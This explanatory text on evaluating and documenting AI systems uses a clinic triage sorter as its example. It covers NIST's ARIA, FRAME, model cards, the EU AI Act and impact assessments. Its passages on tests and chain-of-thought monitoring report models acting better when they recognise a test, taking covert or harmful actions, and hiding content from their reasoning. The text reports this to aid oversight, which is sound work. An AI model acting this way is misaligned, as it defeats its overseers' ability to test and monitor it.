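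These are *proxy scenarios*, harmless tasks that stand in for serious ones. The spoiler task stands in for protecting private or dangerous information. Using proxies makes the test safe and repeatable, but an application that keeps a plot twist secret may not protect medical records as well. Schwartz and colleagues planned to check the scenarios' validity in each round of evaluations.

An application violates its *guardrails* if it releases prohibited content or withholds permitted content. Without the second condition, an application that refused every request would pass.

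### How annotators assess the dialogues

Trained annotators who have passed a test read the dialogues from all three levels. NIST doesn't tell them which level a dialogue comes from, although an attack is often easy to recognise. They begin with *risk assessment*, which includes deciding whether the application violated a guardrail. Other annotators then assess the usefulness of the dialogue. They also assess the content, the interaction between user and application, and the application's style, but only if there was a violation.

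Annotators may judge only what is in the text, without guessing at anyone's intentions. They discuss disagreements and try to reach a consensus. If they can't, the programme keeps the different answers instead of taking a majority vote. Senior annotators then check a sample.

In the pilot reported by NIST (2025), seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 dialogues. The report's tables show how difficult this was. On the question about guardrail violations, annotators first answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. The calibrated results had 49 "yes" and 218 "no" answers. "Yes" made up 29% of the definite answers in the first set and 18% in the second, so anyone who quotes a violation rate should say which set it comes from.

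### The Contextual Robustness Index

The results go into the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which is meant to measure how well an application maintains its performance across real-world contexts and users' expectations. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, describe its structure as a *measurement tree*, with individual answers at the bottom and each point above them summarising the ones below. All answers are scored from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk.

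The calculation starts by averaging the answers to each question. It then combines the questions into one score for annotators and one for users, and takes the mean of the two for each testing level. Model testing has only an annotators' score because no users take part. Field testing sometimes uses medians instead of means. The final step takes the worst level:

CoRIx = max(*M*, *R*, *F*),

where *M*, *R* and *F* are the scores for model testing, red teaming and field testing. NIST had planned to cover four kinds of risk, but the published pilot scores cover only validity and reliability:

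| | Travel planning | Television | Meal planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| CoRIx | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

A different level produced the highest score in each case, which is a reason to use all three. The most interesting case is the meal planner, which did badly on the scripted prompts even though its users were fairly satisfied. Greenberg and colleagues offer three explanations: users may have missed faults that the annotators noticed, the model may handle scripted prompts poorly, or the script may not resemble how people plan meals. The high score also came from a small sample. Taking the maximum prevents two good levels from hiding a bad one, but it also lets one noisy level determine the result.

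The choice between median and mean also affects the result. The television application's field testers gave risk scores of 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0 on five questions, for a median of 5.00 and a mean of 3.33. Using the mean would lower the field testing score from 4.29 to about 3.46, and the overall index would then be the red teaming score of 3.55. Neither choice is obviously wrong, so an assessor should choose between them before seeing the answers.

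In field testing, annotators gave risk scores for superfluous information of 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 to three applications that did different jobs. Such close agreement suggests that the scores reflected the scale or the annotators' habits more than the applications, and the question may not have measured the applications at all.

Greenberg and colleagues warn against ranking the three applications, because the tasks differ and the index has no measure of uncertainty yet. The scores, which draw on 196 sessions with 51 red teamers and 19 field testers, are most useful as a guide to where to look next. ARIA is not a certification programme, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual that describes the elements of an ARIA-style evaluation.

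### FRAME

ARIA's testers worked on general tasks that almost anyone could do. A newer project, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME) at Virginia State University, plans to observe much larger and more specialised groups. Schwartz and Waters (2026), who had both worked on ARIA, set out the plan in March in *Real-World AI Evaluation*. FRAME would measure what they call "user entropy", the variety in how people phrase requests, interpret answers and fit a tool into their work, which most benchmarks treat as noise.

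FRAME would run each scenario in two ways to connect scalable tests with observation. Thousands of panel members would use an AI system as they normally would and record where they got confused, worked around a problem or gave up. Scripted chatbot sessions would cover the same scenarios automatically. People and a language model would then score both sets of results with the same rubric.

This design can separate the effect of how people use the system from errors in automatic scoring. Suppose human scorers find that 5% of scripted sessions and 20% of panel sessions contain work that someone had to redo. The 15-point gap comes from how people use the system. If the language model detects rework in only 9% of the same panel sessions, the automatic scoring misses more than half of it. An organisation that had only scripted sessions and automatic scores would not discover either problem.

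FRAME would publish six kinds of indicators: how much people use a system, how it fits into their tasks, how results differ between groups, early signs of harm, value to the organisation, and long-term effects on culture and society.

This plan has no trial results yet, and Schwartz and Waters leave the exact formulas open. They would recreate workplaces with proxy tasks instead of using an organisation's internal data. This protects privacy but leaves out conditions such as the full waiting room a nurse on the panel would face at work. Organisations can also pay for trials of systems they use. Schwartz and Waters say these sponsors have no say over methods or publication, but that will be easier to judge once a trial produces a result its sponsor doesn't like.

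### What each kind of test costs and shows

The main cost of these methods is people's time, and the cheaper ones leave out more of the setting:

| Method | What it takes | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted tests | An engineer and a set of prompts | Whether the system does what its maker claims; whether an update broke something | What people ask and what they do with the answers |
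| Red teaming | Recruited attackers and trained annotators | Weaknesses that nobody had listed | How often they matter in ordinary use |
| Field testing | Ordinary users, questionnaires and annotators | Confusion, poor answers and unhelpful refusals | Rare failures, and errors that users don't notice |
| FRAME's panels | Large standing panels, shared between sponsors | Rework, workarounds and differences between groups | One organisation's own staff and equipment |
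| Outside validation | Local records and an agreed definition of the outcome | Accuracy for local patients | How staff respond, if the records predate the system |
| Silent run | A live connection and labels for the messages | Accuracy with current messages and equipment | How staff respond to the flags |

Small field tests are best for finding common problems. If 19 testers had no serious trouble, the formula behind the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 15% on the share of users who would have it. The clinics could learn a lot from an afternoon of testing with five nurses, particularly about the layout of the flagged queue, but the test would be too small to estimate missed emergencies.

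A sensible order for the clinics would be scripted tests, then a silent run, then a field test with a few nurses who also keep reading every message. The second group of clinics could reuse the script but would have to repeat the silent run and the field test.

### The test as a setting

A test is a setting, and some language models can recognise it. Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Newer models may well be better at this.

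A model's ability to recognize tests is a problem if it changes how the model behaves. Schoen and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding information from their users, when their reasoning showed that they thought they were being tested. The researchers also manipulated this awareness and found that it was one of the causes of the difference.

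If a model recognises a share *q* of its test cases, the measured rate of harmful action is

*qh*₁ + (1 − *q*)*h*₂,

where *h*₁ is the rate when the model recognises a test and *h*₂ is the rate when it does not. Suppose *h*₁ is 1%, *h*₂ is 5% and the model recognises 60% of the test cases. The test gives 2.6%. If the model mistakes only 5% of real cases for tests, the rate in use will be 4.8%, almost twice as high. More test cases would narrow the confidence interval around 2.6% without bringing it any closer to 4.8%.

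An incident in July 2026 raised the question of whether a model behaves badly in a test because it thinks nothing is at stake. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took harmful action against a real software project, though the institute says no harm resulted. The institute later replayed the scenario with changes and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of harmful action. When the researchers asked the model separately, it often said that such action would be harmful.

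The model may have believed the statement that the target was real and carried on anyway. Its conduct in tests would then be a fair guide to its conduct elsewhere, and nobody could dismiss the bad results as play-acting. It may also not have believed the statement, since a test designer could easily have invented it. In that case, the replay does not show what the model would do if convinced. Either way, telling the model in its instructions that the target is real is not an adequate safeguard. Assessors also cannot rely on asking a model whether an action is wrong, because this model often answered correctly but acted otherwise.

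Newer Claude models took harmful action less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The lower rate alone therefore does not show whether they have improved or have become better at recognising tests.

An AI model may behave better when it recognises a test, so for a buyer, a good result in a staged test is weaker evidence than a bad one. This hardly affects a specialised sorter that only scores messages, but it matters more if the clinics use a language model as an agent that can reply to patients and close messages. The clinics could make the test harder to recognise by replaying real messages through a copy of the real software, with outgoing actions blocked. They could also report results separately for runs in which the model mentions a test, although a model may recognise one without mentioning it. When the agent goes live, it should at first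 only draft replies, not send them, so that the clinics can compare its behaviour with the test results before a mistake reaches a patient.

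## Documenting how the system works

Most of the nurses who will act on the sorter's flags took no part in testing it, and neither did whoever has to investigate a missed heart attack two years from now. What they can learn about the system depends on what somebody wrote down or stored, and whether they have access to it.

"Transparency" can refer to three different things. *Documents* describe the system in general, for example what data the vendor trained it on and when not to use it. *Explanations* concern a single output, such as why the sorter left one message unflagged. *Records*, or logs, are what the software stores as it runs. A vendor can provide plenty of one and none of the others, so "Is your product transparent?" is too vague a question to ask a salesperson.

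NIST distinguishes between transparency, which covers "what happened" in the system, explainability, which covers "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability, which covers "why" it did so and what the decision means to the user. If a patient writes about "a tight band round my ribs" and the sorter does not flag the message, the log shows what happened by recording that version 3.2 gave it a score of 0.08, just under the cut-off of 0.10. An analysis of the score might show that "ribs" lowered it and "tight band" barely raised it, which partly explains how the sorter reached its decision. To understand why, the nurse needs to know that the score reflects how closely a message resembles past urgent ones, so an unflagged message may still be urgent.

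NIST's first category includes design decisions, training data and who decided to deploy the system, so it covers documents as well as logs. NIST also wants the information to suit the recipient's role and knowledge.

### From model cards to the AI Act

The current documents are based on two proposals by AI researchers. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru and colleagues proposed describing datasets in data sheets like those that come with electronic components. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell and colleagues proposed short documents about models, with nine sections including intended use, training data, evaluation data and caveats. The cards would also give test results for separate groups of people.

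The documents grew when companies began to release chatbots and not just models. A *system card* covers the model, the components around it, such as filters, and the developer's tests for dangerous uses. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in 2023. Leading developers now publish them routinely, and some are more than a hundred pages long.

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to write technical documentation before the system goes on sale and to keep it up to date. The sorter could well be high-risk, since the Act's list includes systems for triaging patients in emergency healthcare. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include the design choices and the reasons for them, where the data came from and how people labelled it, the test procedures, and test reports dated and signed by whoever is responsible. The documentation is meant for regulators and the bodies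 that check conformity, so the clinics may never see it.

Under Article 13, the clinics get instructions for use that must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". These cover the system's purpose, limits and expected lifetime, the human oversight it needs, and how to read its logs. Article 15 mentions declaring only accuracy, but Article 13 also requires the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that users can expect. Patients are entitled to less information. Deployers of listed high-risk systems must tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them, and a person seriously affected by a decision can ask what part the system played in it.

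ISO/IEC 12792:2025 is a taxonomy of the information an organisation might disclose about an AI system, from its context of use to its datasets. It gives each item a common name, which helps buyers compare vendors, but it does not settle how much a vendor should disclose. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's quality portal, lists the taxonomy as published, along with a technical specification on explainability, while the European standards on logging and transparency are still in development.

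In July 2026, NIST released a draft called *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, which lists fields that documents about models and datasets should or could contain. The comment period ended in September. NIST plans to offer the final text to a standards organisation, which may change it further. The templates cover models and datasets, so the clinics would still have to document their own rota and flagged queue.

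### What a complete document contains

A useful way to judge each part of a document is to ask what would go wrong without it.

In the part on data, one accurate sentence about labelling is enough for a clinician to spot a careless definition of urgency, such as the earlier one based on how quickly nurses had answered. The part on design covers what the model's training rewards, which components come from other companies, and what the surrounding software does to a message before it reaches the model. Assessors need these details to choose perturbations. For instance, if they know that the portal cuts off long messages, they can test the system with messages that exceed the limit.

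The documentation should state the system's purpose and the effects the clinics expect from it. It should also include test results for the buyer, who needs the number of cases and the results by group as well as the headline figure. The system's limits are documented mainly for the nurses. The version matters most to an investigator, because results for version 3.1 may not hold for version 3.2, and a log is hard to interpret without knowing which model produced it. The document should also say who can overrule the system and who can switch it off.

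Here is a short extract for the sorter, with invented details where the tests so far do not supply them:

| Part | Extract | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.2, with a cut-off of 0.10, in use since 1 March. All results below are for this version and cut-off | Investigators |
| Data | 1.2 million messages from 14 general clinics, 2021–2025; 6% in Spanish; none from cancer hospitals. Two nurses judged whether each message called for a phone call within one hour | Assessors; buyers with different patients |
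| Design | A text model gives each message a score from 0 to 1. Before that, the software removes signatures and sends any message with a photograph to a nurse | Assessors; IT staff |
| Test results | On one day's 10,000 messages, 200 of them urgent, it caught 90% of urgent messages (86–94%) and raised 490 false alarms. In Spanish it caught 70% of 30 urgent messages (54–86%). After nurses reworded the 200, it caught 81% | Buyers; regulators |
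| Limits | Misses nearly one in five urgent messages that contain heavy abbreviations. Do not use for patients having chemotherapy. "Not flagged" does not mean "safe to wait" | Nurses |
| Oversight | Nurses can add or remove any flag. The lead nurse can switch the system off, which puts all messages back in order of arrival. A clinician rereads 500 unflagged messages a week | Nurses; managers |

The figures for Spanish and for reworded messages would not help sell the product, and a vendor could leave them out and still fill every row, for example by writing "performs well on representative data" under test results.

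### How to score transparency

The simplest documentation score is the share of required items that are present. It takes little effort to calculate, and two people will usually agree on it, but a vague statement such as "performs well on representative data" counts as a present item.

A stricter score counts only items that a reader can use. The clinics could give the document to ten nurses and ask, "A patient sends a photograph of a rash and no text. Will the sorter look at it?" If only four find the right answer, the document contains the information but most of the nurses cannot use it. An assessor can use the document if it gives enough detail to repeat a test.

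The strictest score counts items that someone independent of the vendor has confirmed. They might run version 3.2 on new messages, or compare the version listed in the document with the one in the logs.

Suppose the sorter's document should have 40 items. If 36 are present, readers can use 24 and an outsider has confirmed 6, the document scores 90% for items present, 60% for items usable and 15% for items confirmed. The vendor will advertise the 90%. The clinics should look at which items were confirmed, since a confirmed recall figure matters far more than a confirmed office address.

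### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known attempt to score companies' openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers developers of *foundation models*, the large general models on which others build products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition, from December 2025. The team writes 100 indicators, chooses companies, gathers information about them, scores it, then lets the companies respond and improve their disclosures. Of the indicators, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and labour, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects.

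The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them. Seven wrote their own reports, and the team compiled the other six, using AI agents to search for information and checking each item by hand. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. The leading group of IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney, with 14 points each, shared nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks.

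The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025. Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The team rewrote the indicators and, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains, made several stricter, so that a disclosure has to be useful to count. It also scored some secretive companies for the first time. But some companies did become less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the leaders, published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, while IBM's score of 95 shows that a company could meet nearly all of the new indicators.

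The most worrying result for a buyer is that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell how much of a benchmark score comes from contamination. Companies also gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat many of their evaluations.

Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures willingness to prepare a report. It also rates each company on the basis of only one model. Stanford CRFM's list of the scored models includes Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since replaced. The clinics would do better to look up a few relevant indicators, such as whether the developer keeps a change log, than to choose a supplier by its total score.

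A model that the clinics can download isn't necessarily well documented either. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released their models' parameters, yet their average score was 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires. The clinics can test a downloaded model as much as they like, but they may still not know what data it was trained on.

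### Workings that nobody understands

A vendor could publish every parameter of its model and still be unable to explain in plain words why "tight band" counts for so little, because training produced those parameters and nobody chose them one by one. Annex IV requires a description of the system's general logic. A vendor can provide this by describing the type of model and what its training rewarded, even if it does not know the mechanism and so cannot describe it.

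This limit is real, but narrower than it first seems. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it acts, relying on records of doses, benefits and side effects. A document about the sorter can likewise cover what the vendor built it from, how it behaved and where it failed. But without knowing the mechanism, people can't reason confidently about cases nobody has tried. An engineer who understands a bridge can calculate what happens under a heavier lorry. The clinics can't calculate how the sorter will handle dictated messages in Spanish, so they have to test it on them.

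They could also choose a system that anyone can understand, such as the search for 20 alarming phrases considered earlier. On the clinics' scale of costs, the search comes to 3,600 a day and the sorter to 2,490. That difference seems too large to accept for the sake of a complete explanation, but the search might well have been the better choice if it had missed only one more message than the sorter.

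Otherwise, the clinics can use methods that try to explain single outputs after the fact. The most obvious is to delete a phrase and see how the score changes. This can mislead when two phrases do the same job. Suppose a message with both "chest pain" (*A*) and "can't breathe" (*B*) scores 0.82. With only *A* it scores 0.80, with only *B* 0.78, and with neither 0.02. Deleting *A* costs 0.04 and deleting *B* costs 0.02, so neither phrase seems to matter. *Shapley values*, which come from game theory and which Lundberg and Lee popularised in machine learning in 2017, avoid this by averaging over the orders in which the phrases could be added:

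*φ*(*A*) = ½ [*v*(*A*) − *v*(neither)] + ½ [*v*(*A* and *B*) − *v*(*B*)] = ½ (0.78) + ½ (0.04) = 0.41,

where *v* is the score. The same sum for *B* gives 0.39, and the two add up to 0.80, the whole difference between the full message and the one with neither phrase.

With 20 phrases there are over a million combinations, so the software has to sample them, and many are texts that no patient would write. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this weakness in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). They built classifiers that discriminated by race on real cases but not on the artificial inputs that explanation methods generate, so the explanations did not reveal the discrimination. A vendor is unlikely to go that far, but an explanation is still better used as a lead to test than as proof. If it suggests that the model relies on signatures that the software failed to remove, the clinics can delete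 the signatures from 200 messages and measure the change in recall.

### What a model's written reasoning reveals

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. If the clinics used such a model as a sorter, each flag could come with text that looks like an explanation, but the model generates this text too, and it may not match the computation that produced the flag.

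*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes between why a model gave an answer and which steps it took, both of which a reader might want to learn from its chain of thought. This is close to NIST's distinction between "why" and "how". For example, a chain might go through a patient's symptoms correctly but omit that the word "urgent" at the top of the message tipped the decision.

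Despite this, written reasoning has been valuable evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that, in almost every setting it studied, reading a model's chain of thought was substantially better for monitoring it than seeing only its actions and final outputs. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* added a reason to trust written reasoning, because a model that cannot control what it writes will struggle to hide anything in it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several organisations, had already warned that chains of thought might not remain monitorable.

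Chain-of-thought monitorability has begun to weaken. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Jeffrey Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) tracked models' ability to solve problems without writing anything down and their ability to control what the chain contains, both of which make chains less informative. Better text prediction and some changes in architecture increased the first ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase the second. Both abilities are imperfect measures of what a monitor can detect, but the study concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains.

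The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar result by testing models before release. Its report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that many of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, gives some of the figures. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the previous best was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their chains of thought, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The researchers had told the models to leave the content out, so the result does not show how often models do this unprompted.

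The decline may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning chains for being informative about the model's own output. This made the chains more useful to monitors in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately degraded, and it also helped with models they had not degraded. It is unclear whether leading developers will adopt something like it.

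Documentation could at least make the trend visible. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposes that developers report five things: whether qualified outsiders can see the chains of thought and details of the model's architecture, whether people can read the chains, whether the chains match the model's computation, how much harmful behaviour a monitor misses, and how much monitoring the chains adds to monitoring actions alone. Its audit of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind found that each item appeared in at least one developer's reports, but no developer reported all five. Most of the evidence came from private tests, which outsiders would struggle to repeat. Disclosure alone also has limited force. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra and released it anyway.

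The clinics might not see the model's chain of thought at all. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which checked vendors' products in May, OpenAI gave customers summaries of the reasoning instead of the original text, and some Anthropic models showed no reasoning by default. A summary may differ from the original text, which may itself differ from the model's computation. If the model writes that it flagged a mild fever because the patient is having chemotherapy, the clinics can remove the chemotherapy from the record and run the model again. If the model still flags the fever, the stated reason was not necessary for the decision.

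### Secrecy, security and burden

Vendors object that detailed documents help their rivals. Davies and Bearman accept that this objection is sometimes legitimate, since a competitor could use one model's raw chains of thought to train another. The usual answer is to publish a summary, show buyers the test results under contract, and show qualified examiners the rest. The AI Act works roughly this way, because the Annex IV file goes to authorities who must keep it confidential. Secrecy is also harder to justify for some items than for others. Nobody can rebuild the sorter from knowing that it missed 9 of 30 urgent messages in Spanish. Publishing that result might lose the vendor a sale, but buyers have a strong claim to know it.

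Security is a better reason for holding some things back. If the clinics published the phrases that most influence the score, some patients would paste them into requests for repeat prescriptions. The clinics can report that such manipulation works, and how many extra false alarms it caused in tests, without listing the phrases. They should not rely on secrecy for protection, though, because anyone who can send messages and notice how quickly a nurse calls back can work out some of those phrases.

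Documentation is a burden, and NIST says that transparency measures should take account of the resources they need. The Annex IV file could take a small vendor weeks to prepare, though the Act lets small companies use a simplified form. NIST's new templates should also help. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) describes them as a starting point for organisations that cannot develop their own. Much of the documentation comes from tests that the vendor should be running anyway.

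Keeping the document current is probably harder than writing it. If the vendor updates the sorter every month, the testing software can fill in the version, date and results, but a person has to decide whether the limits have changed. Few nurses will study a hundred pages between phone calls, so the clinics could put the limits and oversight rows on one page beside the flagged queue, with the version number at the top, and have the lead nurse replace it before any new version goes live.

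## Documenting the intended consequences

To judge whether the sorter is worth having, an assessor needs to know what effect the clinics want from it, on whom, and compared with what. Even if nurses know all its limits and engineers can trace every flag through the logs, urgent patients might still wait as long as they did before the clinics bought it. The clinics should record the intended effect, the people it is meant for, and the comparison before launch, because afterwards almost any result can pass for success. If waiting times stayed the same but nurses felt less stressed, a manager who had argued for the purchase might sincerely remember that helping the nurses had been the goal.

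### Purpose, behaviour and consequences

People who discuss what a system is for often run several things together:

| Term | Meaning | For the sorter |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | The use that the provider has in mind | Sorting messages to general clinics |
| Intended behaviour | What the system should do with a given input | Flag a message about chest pain; leave a prescription request alone |
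| Intended consequences | The effects that the deployer wants | Urgent patients hear from a nurse sooner |
| Side effects | Other effects, even when everyone uses the system properly | Patients who telephone wait longer, because nurses have moved to the flagged queue |
| Foreseeable misuse | Predictable use outside the purpose | On a busy day, nurses close unflagged messages without reading them |

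A system can behave correctly without having the intended consequences, because a correct flag helps only if a nurse acts on it. The vendor can promise how the system will behave but does not control the nurses' rota, so the clinics have to state the intended consequences themselves.

Side effects and misuse need different remedies. If telephone callers wait longer even though everyone is using the sorter properly, the clinics have to put a nurse back on the phones. To stop nurses from closing unread messages, the software could keep the "close" button inactive until someone has opened the message.

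To foresee misuse, the clinics can work out what each person who will have access to the system could gain by using it in unintended ways. Hurried nurses save time by treating "not flagged" as "safe to wait". Patients get a quicker reply by adding "chest pain" to their messages. Managers might judge nurses by how many flags they dismiss, which would discourage nurses from dismissing false alarms. Most of these misuses leave traces the clinics can count, such as unflagged messages that someone closed within five seconds of opening them.

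### Writing a consequence so that someone can check it

"Safer care through smarter triage" cannot fail, whatever happens to the patients. A checkable statement names an outcome, a measure, a baseline, a time and a result that would count as failure. For the sorter, with invented thresholds, it might look like this:

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Patients with urgent problems hear from a nurse sooner |
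| Measure | Of the urgent messages that arrive in staffed hours, the share whose sender gets a call from a nurse within one hour |
| Baseline | The same share for nursing teams that go on reading messages in order of arrival during the same weeks |
| Time | The first 12 weeks of use |
| Failure | A share below 80%, or less than 10 points above the baseline |
| Side effects to watch | Median waits for ordinary messages and for telephone callers; neither should rise by more than 10% |

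The statement omits the number of flags because more flags can slow care. At the middle cut-off, the sorter raises 670 flags a day and, on the earlier assumptions about staff, 88.5% of urgent patients get a call within the hour. The low cut-off would increase recall to 96% but roughly double the flags to 1,368 a day. Suppose the longer queue cut the share of flagged urgent messages that nurses answer in time from 95% to 75%, and the share of missed ones that they happen to reach in time from 30% to 10%. Only 72% of urgent patients would then get a call within the hour.

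The measure has to include urgent messages that the sorter misses. If the clinics timed only the calls that followed a flag, they would report 95% instead of 88.5%. A clinician who rereads 500 unflagged messages a week will find only about one missed emergency per week, or 13 in 12 weeks, which is just enough to estimate the overall share to within about five points.

Last year's figures can be a misleading baseline if other things have changed since. Suppose 62% of urgent patients got a call within the hour last year and 88% do now with the sorter. If the clinics also hired two nurses in the meantime, and the teams without the sorter have reached 70%, the sorter accounts for 18 points of the improvement, not 26.

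A target can also distort the work. After the government set English hospitals a four-hour limit for dealing with emergency patients, Locker and Mason (2005) found that departures peaked in the 20 minutes before the limit. Nurses under similar pressure might phone at minute 58 to say that someone will call back. The clinics should therefore count only calls in which a nurse deals with the problem, and also record the median wait and the slowest 5%.

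### Impact assessments

An *impact assessment* is a structured record of whom a system may affect and how. An organisation normally completes one before using the system. The main instruments vary greatly in how much they cover the benefits the organisation hopes for.

*Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC 42005, 2025) is guidance for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. It has separate headings for a system's purpose, its intended uses and its unintended uses. Other headings cover benefits and harms, system failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and monitoring and review. The clinics could put their outcome statement under benefits. But since the standard is only guidance, a less careful organisation could write just "improved efficiency" there.

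*Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019) sets out a method for public bodies from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. A team completes a stakeholder impact assessment when it formulates the problem, again before the system goes live, and again while people are using it. The team considers whether its definition of the outcome is fair and widely acceptable, and at the last stage it compares its earlier answers with the system's measured effects. Leslie also notes that every AI project diverts money and effort from something else, so the fairest comparison for the clinics may be with the extra nurses they could have hired for the same price.

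The Government of Canada requires federal departments to complete its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* when they automate administrative decisions. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Departments also give their reasons for automating, including the benefits they expect for clients and the performance they expect against their targets. They complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, publish the final version, and review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

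A project can score at most 169 points on the risk questions. Its score as a percentage of that maximum puts it in one of four levels, from little or no impact to very high impact, and higher levels require stricter safeguards. A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points can take 15% off its risk score. Suppose a project has 93 risk points, or 55%, which is Level III (high impact). It stays there with 61 mitigation points, but one more lowers its score to 79, or 47%, and moves it to Level II (moderate impact), where the safeguards are less strict.

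The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so on questions about risk, the less a team knows, the safer its project looks. Because the score covers only risk and mitigation, it does not measure whether clients later got the benefits the department expected.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an advice note that is not official EU guidance, sets out a method for EU-funded researchers that keeps unlike risks separate. For each right, the method rates likelihood and severity on four levels, without numeric scores or averaging, according to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026). A serious threat to patients' privacy would therefore stay visible even if every other right looked safe.

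Under the AI Act, a fundamental rights impact assessment becomes compulsory on 2 December 2027 for many deployers of listed high-risk systems. They include public bodies, private providers of public services such as healthcare, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Article 27, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces, requires the deployer to describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, the people it is likely to affect and the specific risks of harm to them. The deployer must also describe human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must then send the results to a market surveillance authority.

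The list has no entry for benefits, so the clinics could comply without writing down that they want urgent patients to get faster calls. The omission is understandable in a law about rights, but it is hard to judge whether a risk to patients is acceptable without knowing how they are meant to benefit. The clinics should therefore attach their outcome statement anyway.

The questionnaire that deployers will have to use is still a draft. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the Commission is accepting comments until 15 January 2027 and has invited deployers to try the draft on their own systems.

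### Published specifications for general-purpose models

The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list the consequences of every deployment. Some developers instead publish a specification of how they want the model to behave. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* reports that only OpenAI and Anthropic had published one at the time of its review.

OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, consists largely of rules. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) counted 405 of them. Each rule has one of five levels of authority, and higher-level rules override lower-level ones. Some rules are fixed limits, while others are defaults that apply when nobody has expressed a preference. Anthropic's document, *Claude's constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), relies more on explanation and on the model's judgement. It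 describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Anthropic uses the document in training, but acknowledges that a model may not always match it.

Leaving decisions to the model's judgement makes it harder to say what the developer intended. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) criticised Anthropic for this, arguing that if the AI decides how to balance competing principles, nobody has specified what it should do when they conflict. Anthropic's current constitution, which came later, gives more guidance on priorities, but the criticism still partly applies.

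A long list of rules can also contain conflicts. Xie and colleagues had a language model search OpenAI's document for pairs of rules at the same level that no answer could satisfy together. It reported 13 candidates, and the researchers confirmed five. For example, one rule is that the model should not change parts of a text that the user did not ask it to change, and another is that code should normally run. If a user wants comments added to a faulty program and asks for only code in reply, the model has to break one of these rules. Five conflicts among 405 rules is not many, although the search may have missed others.

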